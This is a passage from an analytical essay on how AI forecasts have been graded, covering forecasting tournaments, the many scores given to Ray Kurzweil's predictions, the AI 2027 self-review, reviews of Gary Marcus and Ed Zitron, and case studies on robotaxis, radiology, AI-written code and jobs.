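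Prieto found that forecasters expected too much from hardware and economic measures in the earlier period, but warned that this period felt quite different from what came next. Three years later, the AI Digest survey found that forecasters had expected too little AI revenue. Forecasters may have changed, or the boom may have arrived faster than people who had seen its beginning expected. The questions also differed, since one set covered stock indexes and the other covered AI companies' sales.

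By 2025, two years after ChatGPT's release, the benchmark errors were smaller and went in both directions. Two differences between the sets of forecasts would shrink the underestimates even if forecasters had learned nothing. The AI Digest forecasts looked about one year ahead and came from people unusually confident in AI, while those in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament looked two years or more ahead and came from a more skeptical group. In Todd's October 2026 review, which covers the following 18 months, superforecasters again underestimated progress the most. Experts were closer but also underestimated it.

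The fairest test of whether ChatGPT changed the direction of the errors would compare forecasts on the same questions from before and after its release. Metaculus has most of the data for this. When Prieto stopped counting in June 2023, 42 of the 111 questions had no clear answer yet, and some had deadlines years away. Grading those questions in the same four groups, and separating forecasts made before November 2022 from later ones, would show whether the crowd still overestimated progress in hardware and underestimated it on benchmarks after the release.

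## Individual forecasters graded claim by claim

Well-known commentators on AI rarely enter forecasting tournaments, so they usually have no score. Some reviewers have tried to calculate one by collecting a person's predictions and grading them all. They have focused most on the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose success rate is 86, 42, 30 or 7 percent, depending on the review.

### Four scores for Ray Kurzweil

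Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 and graded them himself. He rated 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He got his figure of 86 percent correct by combining the first two groups.

Stuart Armstrong, in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements to get a second opinion on them. Nine volunteers rated the statements as true, weakly true, weakly false or false, or said that they couldn't decide. Of their ratings, 42 percent were true or weakly true and 46 percent were false or weakly false. Another group, from a website where volunteers earn points for good works, was harsher, with 30 percent true and 57 percent false.

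The 7 percent comes from a 2022 review of well-known futurists by Luu, the programmer who later reviewed Ed Zitron. It mostly covers different predictions from the 86 percent, though people often compare the two figures as if they covered the same ones. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, repeated the 86 percent in an article that cited a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions. Luu graded that list as it stood when the article appeared. Of its roughly 67 items, about 40 concern 2019 and only about 15 concern 2009, whereas the 147 predictions behind the 86 percent all concern 2009. Luu found 4 correct out of the 59 that seemed gradable. The Wikipedia list therefore doesn't support the 86 percent, but Luu's result doesn't establish what the 147 should have scored.

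Kurzweil's own score and the volunteers' scores do cover the same chapters, and several differences in method separate them.

Kurzweil counts 12 near misses as correct because he had specified decades rather than single years. They add eight percentage points to his score, which would otherwise be 78 percent.

Reviewers also disagree about how many predictions the book contains. Kurzweil counted 108 in an earlier review and 147 in 2010, and Armstrong counted 172. Kurzweil predicted, for example, that intelligent roads would be used for long-distance travel but local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half the available credit for expecting local roads to stay the same. But splitting predictions into parts explains only a little of the gap in scores. Even if all 25 of Armstrong's extra statements were false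 and Kurzweil's own grades were otherwise right, his score would fall only from 86 to 74 percent.

Most of the rest comes from how generously a grader reads the words. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and marked this true because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and wore small music players as pins. He also predicted displays that project images directly onto the eyes, and marked that true because some military units used them and a few companies sold them. Luu marked a similar prediction wrong, pointing out that pilots already had head-mounted displays in 1999, so limited use ten years later was no sign of foresight. This suggests that if a reading of a prediction was already true when the prediction was made, the grader should choose a stricter reading or treat the prediction as trivial.

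Luu's strict grading can also hide correct predictions. Kurzweil expected "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" to be in wide use by 2019. Neural networks were, but genetic algorithms, which improve a program by imitating evolution, were not. Luu graded the whole statement wrong because of the "and". The score therefore gives no credit for the half about neural networks, which for a record of AI predictions is one of the most interesting things Kurzweil got right. Luu also left three items about nanotechnology and flying vehicles unchecked, reasoning that the score was already too low for them to matter. An exclusion shouldn't depend on how the forecaster is doing, although the effect here is small, since even the lenient version of Luu's count is only 7 out of 62, or 11 percent.

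Graders can also have the facts wrong. A reader of Armstrong's results suggested that volunteers might not know about recent technology, while Kurzweil might think it more widespread than it is. The reader proposed showing volunteers Kurzweil's evidence and counting how many changed their grades. Another check is to give half the graders a reversed version of each prediction, such as "computers are *not* commonly embedded in clothing". If graders mark 60 percent of the originals and 60 percent of the reversed versions as true, they are too ready to agree with what they read.

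### Combining the volunteers' ratings

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise, with 34 volunteers rating 105 of Kurzweil's statements about 2019. Half of all the ratings were "false" and 12 percent were "true". Luu argues that adding up the ratings is meaningless because volunteers could skip statements, and prefers to average the ratings for each statement on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false) and round to the nearest grade. By that method, 3 of the 105 statements, or about 3 percent, were graded true.

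The objection about skipping is weak for this round, because 24 of the 34 volunteers graded every statement. Averaging also distorts the grades. If seven of ten graders call a statement true, two call it weakly true and one calls it false, the average is 1.6, which rounds to "weakly true" even though most graders chose "true". Averaging also pulls ratings away from the false end. Luu counts 32 statements, or 30 percent, as false, while 50 percent of the individual ratings were "false". A compiler who wants one grade per statement should use the one that most graders chose.

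Both groups of volunteers judged more of Kurzweil's statements about 2009 false than true, and the results for 2019 were worse. Nearly all the statements predicted more technology than existed when he wrote them, so most of his errors overestimated progress. He did better on a famous question about AI, predicting in a book he wrote in the 1980s that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998. One did in 1997.

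### The forecasts of the AI Futures Project

The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how AI might take over AI research during 2027. Its writers said that events in the scenario moved faster than their median expectation, so its errors don't fully reflect what they believed. In February 2026, two of them, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, graded its predictions for 2025.

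They calculated a pace instead of a hit rate. A pace of 1 means that a quantity grew as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario predicted that the leading AI company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication, so by a simple count of months its value grew at about a third of the predicted pace.

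The AI Futures Project put the overall pace at about 0.65, so something the scenario placed a year away would take about a year and a half. But averaging the 15 predictions equally gives 0.75, and their median is 0.84. The figures differ because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, and most of those quantities grew roughly on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category instead, because they think computing power is a weaker measure of progress than what AI can do with it. A grader should normally choose the weights before seeing the results, but this choice made their scenario look less accurate, so they can't have made it to flatter themselves.

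Another difference comes from a mistake in a graph. The scenario's supporting material plotted how quickly AI's time horizon, the length of software task that it can complete, would grow. The time horizon actually grew at 0.66 times the pace on the graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of the forecasting model that the team had meant to plot. A fair record should grade the graph, because readers saw it, and add a note about the model.

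The research speed-up was the hardest item to grade. By the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was helping AI research about as much as they had originally thought it was at the start of the year, but they had since lowered that starting estimate. In a reply to a reader, they said that there had been significant progress during 2025 and that the grade was "arguably" too harsh. The forecast got the level wrong but may have been closer on growth, so a compiler should record the two separately.

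Most of the scenario's descriptive predictions held up. The team expected AI agents that act as personal assistants to struggle to find users, and those agents did. The team conceded that a passage about how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when they published it. They had predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but estimated the real lead at zero to two months.

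By July 2026, with more data, the team's preliminary estimate of the overall pace had risen to about 0.75. The team had pushed its forecast dates later during 2025, but AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

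The largest change came on November 10. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress about 1.7 times, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

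Their forecasting model had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November below 4 percent. If the estimate is right, that forecast has a Brier score above 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1. But METR wouldn't be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, so a record should mark this undershoot as provisional. The scenario's overshoots for 2025 should also stay in the record, whatever happens in 2027.

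### Gary Marcus and the two AI pipelines

davegoldblatt's March 2026 dataset of 2,218 claims from 474 of Gary Marcus's posts covers the skeptical side more completely than any other review. It avoids the problem of picking famous quotations, but at almost five claims a post, it mixes forecasts with many statements about what AI was like at the time.

According to readers who discussed the dataset on frontpage, a site that copies discussions from Hacker News, Marcus did well on claims about the weaknesses of language models, such as their unreliability and security flaws, but badly on claims that the AI boom would collapse. davegoldblatt replied that the two AI pipelines agreed about the security claims and the predictions of a bubble but disagreed on edge cases.

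One reader noticed that Marcus's accuracy had improved each year and counted this in his favor. The same reader thought many of the predictions marked wrong hadn't had time to come true. If the claim was that the bubble would burst eventually, it should have been labeled "open" in March 2026. Another reader thought Marcus had become more careful, criticizing language models only where most people already agreed and keeping his grander predictions too vague to be proven wrong.

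The pipelines differ too much to serve as two independent graders. The Claude pipeline covers all 2,218 claims and supplied the published figures. It relied on the model's own judgment and has no published table of sources, so the evidence behind its grades is hard to check. The ChatGPT pipeline grouped the claims into 164 themes and checked them against documents from AI companies. Its evidence is clearer, but it comes from the businesses Marcus criticizes, and a reader objected that a company's blog is unlikely to confirm criticism of the company.

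The most common complaint was that no human had verified any verdict. davegoldblatt called this a "fair critique" and asked readers to report mistakes, but one reader replied that they shouldn't have to do the compiler's work. One person could check 100 randomly chosen claims in about 22 hours, assuming 13 minutes per claim, the average time an expert needed to check tournament questions by hand. This would estimate the error rate to within about ten percentage points, and a separate sample of Marcus's forecasts would show whether the models graded those less reliably than the rest.

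Another reader suggested linking claims that belong to the same argument, so that a true claim earns less credit when Marcus used it to support a false one. For example, language models do make things up, but that doesn't prove that the companies selling them will fail. The links would be useful, but reducing the credit would make a writer who is right about a problem and wrong about its consequences look wrong about both. It is better to grade each claim as written and separately count how often the conclusions came true.

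### Ed Zitron's predictions about AI companies

Luu reviewed the predictions of Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, after seeing a Reddit list of his failed ones. The list was from a forum for people who want AI to advance faster, so Luu suspected it might be cherry-picked. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking for right or wrong ones, and then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. This is better than collecting only failures, but the selection still depended on what ChatGPT found.

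Reading the original posts exposed a mistake in the Reddit list, which counted as a failure Zitron's supposed prediction that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised a lot more money. Luu also threw out several of ChatGPT's entries because ChatGPT had misread the post, usually in a way that made Zitron look wrong.

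However, Luu left out the OpenAI prediction because it was nearly a tautology. OpenAI's own projections had its costs exceeding its revenue, so the company would almost certainly have to find money or fail. Luu also left out claims that nobody could prove false and claims that hadn't yet been settled, such as that AI will never progress to AGI. False statements about the present were omitted too, including one from December 2024 that generative AI products had been "trapped in amber" for over a year.

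Leaving out false descriptions of the present raises Zitron's score, while leaving out the OpenAI prediction lowers it. The rule is reasonable if it applies to everyone, but Luu gave Kurzweil credit in an earlier review for predicting that the world economy would keep growing through 2019, which was also a very safe bet. Publishing the excluded items would let readers apply the same rule to both men.

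Luu concluded that Zitron had been wrong about roughly everything that could be graded. For example, Google forecast that its Gemini chatbot would have 500 million users by the end of 2025. Zitron called the number so unrealistic that Google's chief executive should have been fired, but Gemini reached 750 million. Zitron also argued that language models wouldn't get much better than they were in 2024, because they would keep making things up. They did get better, partly because developers had them test their own code and correct it.

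Luu read Zitron's strongest language as a confidence of at least 99.9999 percent. This conversion matters much more under a logarithmic score than under the Brier score. A failed prediction made with 99.9999 percent confidence gets a logarithmic score of −13.8, compared with −3.0 at 95 percent confidence. The corresponding Brier scores are 1.00 and 0.90. People exaggerate when they are angry, so it would be fairer to cap the confidence assigned to heated language at the same level for everyone and publish the results with and without the cap.

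Luu is the review's only human grader, and his contempt for Zitron's reasoning is obvious. He expected the post to contain errors, and corrected one after a reader pointed out that Zitron had probably been writing about GPT-4.5, not GPT-5. Luu has reviewed other people favorably, which is evidence against a general habit of marking forecasters down. Zitron once wrote that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time", though he said he stood by the prediction he was discussing. Luu noticed that Zitron made fewer dated predictions after that, which leaves later graders with less to check.

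### Two records by the forecasters themselves

The roboticist Rodney Brooks is a skeptic who puts dates on his predictions. On January 1, 2018, he published a list of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates running to 2050. He has reviewed the list every January since, starting with *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019).

Some of his dates are deadlines and others mean "no earlier than". For example, he expected no robot to seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. He marked a few things as not happening in his lifetime. Because he published the dates from the start, nobody has to guess how long a skeptic meant by "a long way off", and an early arrival would clearly count against him.

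Brooks's yearly reviews need careful reading because his robot dog prediction could be proved wrong at any time before 2048 but can't be confirmed until then. The first review covered one year of a 32-year list, so it could settle very little. Brooks grades his own predictions, but anyone can repeat the grading from the original list.

The State of AI Report makes predictions over a much shorter horizon, always the next 12 months. Its writers never edit a prediction's wording, and they publish a reason for each grade. Their 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses give a score of 48 percent if only full hits count, 57 percent if partial hits get half credit, and 67 percent if partial hits get full credit.

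Other reviewers' rules would have graded one partial hit differently. The report predicted a backlash against data centers in the United States that would affect the 2026 elections. The backlash became a campaign issue, but the writers didn't find the predicted effect on election results, so they gave themselves half credit. This would be a miss under the rule Luu applied to Kurzweil's predictions joined by "and", or one hit and one miss if a grader split the sentence as Armstrong did.

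How a grader treats late predictions also matters. The writers say timing was the most common problem among their misses. In 2018 they predicted that access to chip companies in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They graded this a miss in 2019, but chips were at the center of American export controls by 2022. Their 2023 prediction that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model also came true after its deadline. By Kurzweil's standard, both predictions might count as "essentially correct".

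The partial grades deserve particular attention because the writers grade themselves. They gave partial credit to 8 of their first 59 predictions and to 5 of their latest 10. Only 2 of the latest 10 were fully correct, the fewest of any year, but counting each partial grade as half a correct prediction brings the year's score to 45 percent, slightly above the score for 2018.

### How the mix of claims changes a score

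The State of AI Report also sorted its predictions by topic in July 2026, before grading the latest ten. Its topic table covers 57 of the 59 predictions graded by then, leaving out one hit and one miss.

| Topic | Predictions | Hits | Partial hits | Misses | Score with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 16 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 63% |
| Industry | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 75% |
| Hardware | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 44% |
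| Policy | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Geopolitics | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 38% |
| Investment | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 38% |
| Biology, safety and media | 9 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 67% |

The smaller topics have too few predictions to establish a real difference in skill, but they illustrate how the mix of topics affects a total score. Suppose a forecaster is right 75 percent of the time about industry and 38 percent about investment. With no change in skill, the forecaster's total score would be 68 percent if 80 percent of the predictions concerned industry and the rest investment, but 45 percent if those shares were reversed.

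Skeptics are harder to grade when they also make financial claims. An AI company can fail while its models are still improving, and it can grow quickly while its models remain unreliable. A single score for Zitron's predictions about company finances and his claims about what language models can do would therefore not measure his accuracy on either.

Trivial claims can make almost any record look good. Suppose a commentator makes ten bold predictions with 99 percent confidence and all ten fail, for a Brier score of 0.98. If the same person also makes 90 safe statements with 99 percent confidence and all come true, the average drops to about 0.10, far better than the 0.25 for saying 50 percent every time. That average would mislead readers who care about the bold predictions. Luu found a milder version of this in Kurzweil's record, where the correct predictions tended to be dull, such as continued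 economic growth and wide use of hearing implants.

The same commentator would look quite different in a record of hits and misses, with 90 percent correct. Whoever compiles the record therefore needs to sort the claims before grading them, and give separate results for statements about the present, safe predictions, financial predictions and predictions about capabilities.

### Why scores from different reviews can't be ranked

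Kurzweil's 7 percent and the State of AI Report's 48 percent aren't directly comparable measures of forecasting skill, because Kurzweil was predicting ten or twenty years ahead and the report's writers only one. The report's predictions were also written to be graded, while Luu took Kurzweil's from a list on Wikipedia. The AI Futures Project's 65 percent measures the speed of progress compared with a scenario, so it isn't a success rate.

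Even when one person grades every forecaster, the percentages can be a poor measure of foresight. In Luu's 2022 review, the economist Bryan Caplan was right 100 percent of the time and the programmer Steve Yegge 50 percent. Caplan mostly bet against other people's wild predictions, which wins bets but doesn't require knowing what technology will do. Luu thought Yegge's general vision of the future was quite accurate. Luu gave no percentage to Bill Gates and other early leaders of Microsoft because they were vague about dates, but admired their foresight more than that of any futurist on the list.

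Another reviewer can also judge the same kind of evidence more leniently. The blog Cold Takes called the record of three science fiction writers "fine", with Isaac Asimov right about half the time and Robert Heinlein closer to 35 percent. Luu objected that these figures left out near misses instead of counting them as wrong, and that some of the "right" predictions said only that something "may well" happen. Luu accepted that the three would score much higher than Kurzweil even under a stricter count.

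People can be ranked when they answer the same questions at about the same time. The AI Futures Project reports that its staff member Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413 people in AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025, and that Kokotajlo came 41st. Dates still mattered, since Kokotajlo came 8th among the 138 people who, like him, answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model. The project gave results only for staff who agreed to be named. Lifland stayed anonymous because he had chosen the scoring method and decided the outcomes.

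When people made their predictions separately, a compiler can measure how hard each prediction was by finding out what others believed at the time. One reader of Armstrong's results remembered reading Kurzweil's book in high school when it came out and marking in the margins whether each prediction seemed right. If that copy survives, a compiler could use it to compare Kurzweil's accuracy with that of one well-informed teenager, though another reader pointed out that agreeing with a prediction is easier than thinking of it. For predictions that are still open, such as Brooks's remaining ones and the State of AI Report's nine for 2027, a panel could assign probabilities now without being told who made them, and a grader could later compare each forecaster with the panel.

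## Predictions about cars, radiology, coding and jobs

Tournament forecasters mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests. Elsewhere they erred in both directions, overestimating computing hardware and underestimating AI companies' revenue. Four cases let a grader judge AI's capabilities, products and effects separately. These cases are too famous to show how often forecasters err, but they show where each forecast went wrong.

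### Self-driving cars

Elon Musk made at least 16 dated statements about self-driving Teslas between 2013 and 2019. Fifteen didn't come true on time. The other, that a Tesla could handle 90 percent of its owner's miles by 2015, came true only for highways. In June 2016 he said complete autonomy was less than two years away and regulators would need at least another year. A compiler should record this as two forecasts, one of the capability by 2018 and one of the product in 2019 or later.

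Carmakers made narrower promises but still missed them. Durbin (2016) reported in *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021* that Ford would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals on the road within five years, in high volumes and at first for ride-hailing. BMW, Intel and Mobileye planned a car with a steering wheel for 2021. Ford limited its promise to "geo-fenced areas", zones that the car wouldn't leave. Durbin's story doesn't mention that limit, so a grader who relied on the story might test Ford against a car that can drive anywhere. Ford missed even the geo-fenced target, and in 2022 it closed Argo AI, the company it had funded to build the technology.

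Keenable lists two more executives. Carlos Ghosn, then head of Renault and Nissan, promised self-driving cars by the end of the decade. John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025. Zimmer was predicting an effect of the technology, which required the technology, the product and a change in people's habits all to be in place.

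Skeptics offered fewer dates. In the scorecard he began in 2018, Rodney Brooks predicted that driverless taxis able to pick people up anywhere within even a limited area would arrive no earlier than 2032. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said in 2019 that he had given up on cars that drive themselves everywhere and didn't know whether he would live to see them.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in a suburb of Phoenix in October 2020, and to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities with the service by September 2026. Waymo (2026) reported 90 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 127 million driverless miles.

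The service still has limits. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways after three cars drove into a construction closure and another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, for the second time that year. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that remote staff assisted the cars about four times per 100 rides.

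| Forecast | Kind | Due | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2016: complete autonomy in under two years | Capability | 2018 | Overshoot |
| Ford, 2016: a car with no wheel or pedals in ride services | Product | 2021 | Overshoot; Tesla put such a car into service in September 2026 |
| Musk, 2019: over a million Tesla robotaxis the next year | Product | 2020 | Overshoot; Tesla has about 1,300 |
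| Zimmer, 2016: private ownership all but ends in major US cities | Effect | 2025 | Overshoot |
| Brooks, 2018: taxis that pick up anywhere in an area | Product | 2032 at the earliest | Undershoot, on an ordinary reading |
| Wozniak, 2019: perhaps never in his lifetime | Capability | None | Open |

The Tesla count comes from Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. A strict grader could still count Brooks's prediction as correct, on the grounds that a Waymo car may stop a short walk from the passenger or that remote staff step in. But eight years before the earliest date he gave, passengers in San Francisco already had something very close to the service he described. The promoters were wrong to expect driverless cars everywhere within a few years, but Brooks was also wrong to expect a much smaller service to take well over a decade.

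More forecasts fall due at the end of this month. Waymo was providing about 400,000 paid rides a week in February 2026, when one of its chief executives set out a path to a million, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). In November the company still put the figure at more than half a million. FutureSearch, which publishes machine-written forecasts, gives only about a 10 percent chance that Waymo's next reported figure will be above 880,000. Musk said in January that Tesla would probably have fully autonomous vehicles in a quarter to half of the United States by the end of 2026. The great majority of its robotaxis are in Texas and Florida, and serving everyone in both states would reach only about one American in six.

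Musk's newest forecast is unusually easy to score because it includes a probability. *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that he expects the system to work worldwide next year. If the forecast fails, its Brier score will be 0.98. Minutes after making it, Musk was more cautious when a shareholder asked about owning a Cybercab, Tesla's car without a steering wheel.

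### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton predicted that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. In 2021, when the five years ended, Freeman and colleagues published a review in the *BMJ* of AI systems that read mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. Of the 36 systems in the review's large comparisons, 34 were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than two or more radiologists deciding together.

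Google researchers had reported a better result in 2020, when their system beat six radiologists on 500 mammograms. Hinton's forecast still overshot, because it was about radiologists in general, who also read scans of lungs, brains and bones, though a lenient grader could give him some credit for the mammogram result.

By 2026 the evidence on mammograms had changed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, with no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. In interim results, AI had cut the work of reading the images by 44 percent.

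The trial can't show whether Hinton's forecast came true, even five years late, because it didn't test AI against radiologists. It tested software that helped decide which images needed a second reader and marked suspicious areas for the radiologist. The software evidently works and lets fewer people screen the same number of women. It saves less work in the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

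Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists looks worse than his forecast. Mousa (2025), in *The algorithm will see you now*, reports that American residency programs offered a record 1,208 diagnostic radiology positions in 2025, and that the average radiologist earned 48 percent more than in 2015. Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055*, counted about 37,500 radiologists treating Medicare patients in 2023. They projected that this number would grow by about a quarter by 2055, even if the number of training places did not grow.

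A doctor who started training in 2016 will probably work until about 2050, so it is too early for a final judgment on the advice. Ten years on, anyone who followed it has given up a well-paid job in a field short of workers. If AI cuts the need for radiologists in the 2040s, the advice may turn out to suit people entering training later, but that would not make it good advice in 2016.

### Coding

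On March 10, 2025, Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90 percent of "the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. The window for the first forecast ended on September 10, 2025, and whether that forecast came true depends on whose code a grader counts.

| Whose code | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
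| American contributors to GitHub, a site where programmers share code | AI wrote about 30 percent of new functions in the Python language at the end of 2024 | Overshoot |
| Major companies | Estimates of 25 to 30 percent | Overshoot |
| Anthropic, according to Amodei | In October 2025 he said the forecast had come true there | Hit, or a few weeks late |
| Anthropic, according to its securities filing | Over 90 percent of code contributions in September 2026 | Met by then, but the filing doesn't show when |

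The GitHub figure is from *Who is using AI to code?* by Daniotti and colleagues. It predates the forecast, so it can't show what happened by September 2025, but the share would have had to triple in about nine months. The company estimates are from Keenable, which graded the forecast as a miss but conceded that the percentage varies by organization. Infobae reported the filing in October 2026, in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*

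Amodei was talking about AI's effect on jobs when he made the forecast, which suggests that he meant programmers everywhere. But he introduced it with "what we are finding", which could refer to his own company. Someone compiling the record in March 2025 would probably have applied the forecast to the whole industry, because listeners had no reason to take "the code" to mean Anthropic's. On that reading, the forecast was an overshoot. The separate entry for Anthropic would be a hit or a near miss.

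Even an industry-wide figure for AI-written code depends on whether the grader averages across programmers or counts all the code together. According to the filing, Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Suppose 20 of 1,000 programmers write 45 times as much as the others, and AI writes 95 percent of their code and 30 percent of everybody else's. Averaged across programmers, AI's share is 31 percent. But the 20 heavy users produce almost half of all the code, so AI writes 61 percent of the total. Both figures are correct, so a forecaster could choose whichever was closer to the prediction.

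Writing code is also different from doing a programmer's job. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that AI writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88 percent of code changes still need a person to steer or contribute. In 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that AI would replace the vast majority of programmers within a year. His forecast was about AI's effect on jobs, and it overshot, even though AI now writes nearly all the code at one leading company.

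Among the pessimists, Brooks (2017) wrote that no program could understand a one-page program as well as a student after a month of a first programming class. This was true in 2017, and he used it to argue that AI was a long way from writing AI systems better than people can. He gave no date, so no deadline has passed. Nine years later, AI is well ahead of the beginning student and writes most of the code at the companies that build AI. Whether it writes AI systems better than people do is still in dispute.

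### Jobs

In May 2025 Amodei also told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. The investor Marc Andreessen had argued in *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment* (2023) that AI couldn't raise overall unemployment because regulation already made AI illegal across most of the economy.

Each of them can cite a November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios summarized in *1m+ missing jobs*. American white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023 and is 1.5 million below its pre-pandemic trend. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period, so total employment grew by 3.7 million. The gap comes from companies hiring fewer people, not from layoffs, which fits Amodei's concern about entry-level work.

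The report names AI only as a possible cause. The fall began about five months after ChatGPT came out, when few companies could have reorganized their work around it. Higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic probably explain more of the early decline. The 1.5 million figure also depends on the trend line. If office work had grown unusually fast before the pandemic, part of the gap would have opened without AI.

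Even if AI had caused the entire gap, the effect would be far smaller than Amodei forecast. The American labor force is about 170 million people, so if every missing office worker were unemployed, they would add less than one percentage point to the unemployment rate. But the forecast is still open, because his five years run until May 2030.

Andreessen's claim has no deadline. It has held up for three years, as overall employment has grown. His reasoning has held up less well, since regulators have allowed AI into taxis and hospitals. A compiler should grade the claim and the reasoning separately.

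Some occupations show a clearer decline. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that call center employment is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. This decline is evidence against any forecast that AI would have no effect on jobs, although the timing alone can't prove that chatbots caused it.

Brooks's 2017 essay disputes a news story that said robots would take half of existing jobs in 10 to 20 years, and would cut the number of American grounds and maintenance workers from a million to 50,000. He called the claims "ludicrous" because no robots were doing that work. Nothing close to that 95 percent cut has happened, so Brooks is ahead. But the story's range of dates runs from 2027 to 2037, so a record can't yet count him as right.

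### Where the forecasts went wrong

| Case | Capability | Product or use | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Overshoot by Musk | Overshoots by Musk and Ford; undershoot by Brooks | Overshoot by Zimmer |
| Radiology | Overshoot by Hinton | No forecast | Hinton's advice was wrong after ten years |
| Coding | No dated forecast | Amodei: overshoot for the industry, hit or near miss for Anthropic | Overshoot by Schmidt |
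| Jobs | No forecast | No forecast | Both forecasts open |

Apart from Amodei's forecast as it applies to Anthropic, every optimistic forecast in this section whose date has passed was too early, whereas forecasts of test scores have mostly been too low. The forecasts that were too early include those of what AI could do on roads and in hospitals, so the direction of error doesn't depend only on whether a forecast is about ability or use. Driving and reading scans are abilities, but nobody can measure them with a fixed set of questions that a model gets right or wrong.

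The comparison is also flawed because the test-score forecasts came from groups who answered set questions, while most of the predictions in this section came from executives with something to sell. Executives might have overestimated test scores too, and a panel might have made better predictions about cars. Separating the effect of the question type from that of the forecaster type would require a panel that had answered both kinds of question in 2016. Grace and colleagues' survey comes closest, but its three physical tasks are too few.

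### Why use lags behind ability

Most of the delay for cars was the time it took to get from a good demonstration to a reliable car. In 2017 Musk said that making a car work 99.9 percent of the time was not the real trick, because nobody would fall asleep in a car that crashed one time in a thousand. One failure per thousand miles would be 1,000 failures per million miles. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars had 6 collisions per million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, counting even minor contact. According to Kothari, Waymo needed ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles and one year to drive the next 10 million. It had passed 200 million by August 2026.

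A test score hides this problem because it is an average. A system that gets 99 percent of test questions right looks nearly perfect, but it will finish a 100-step job only 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰) if any error spoils the result.

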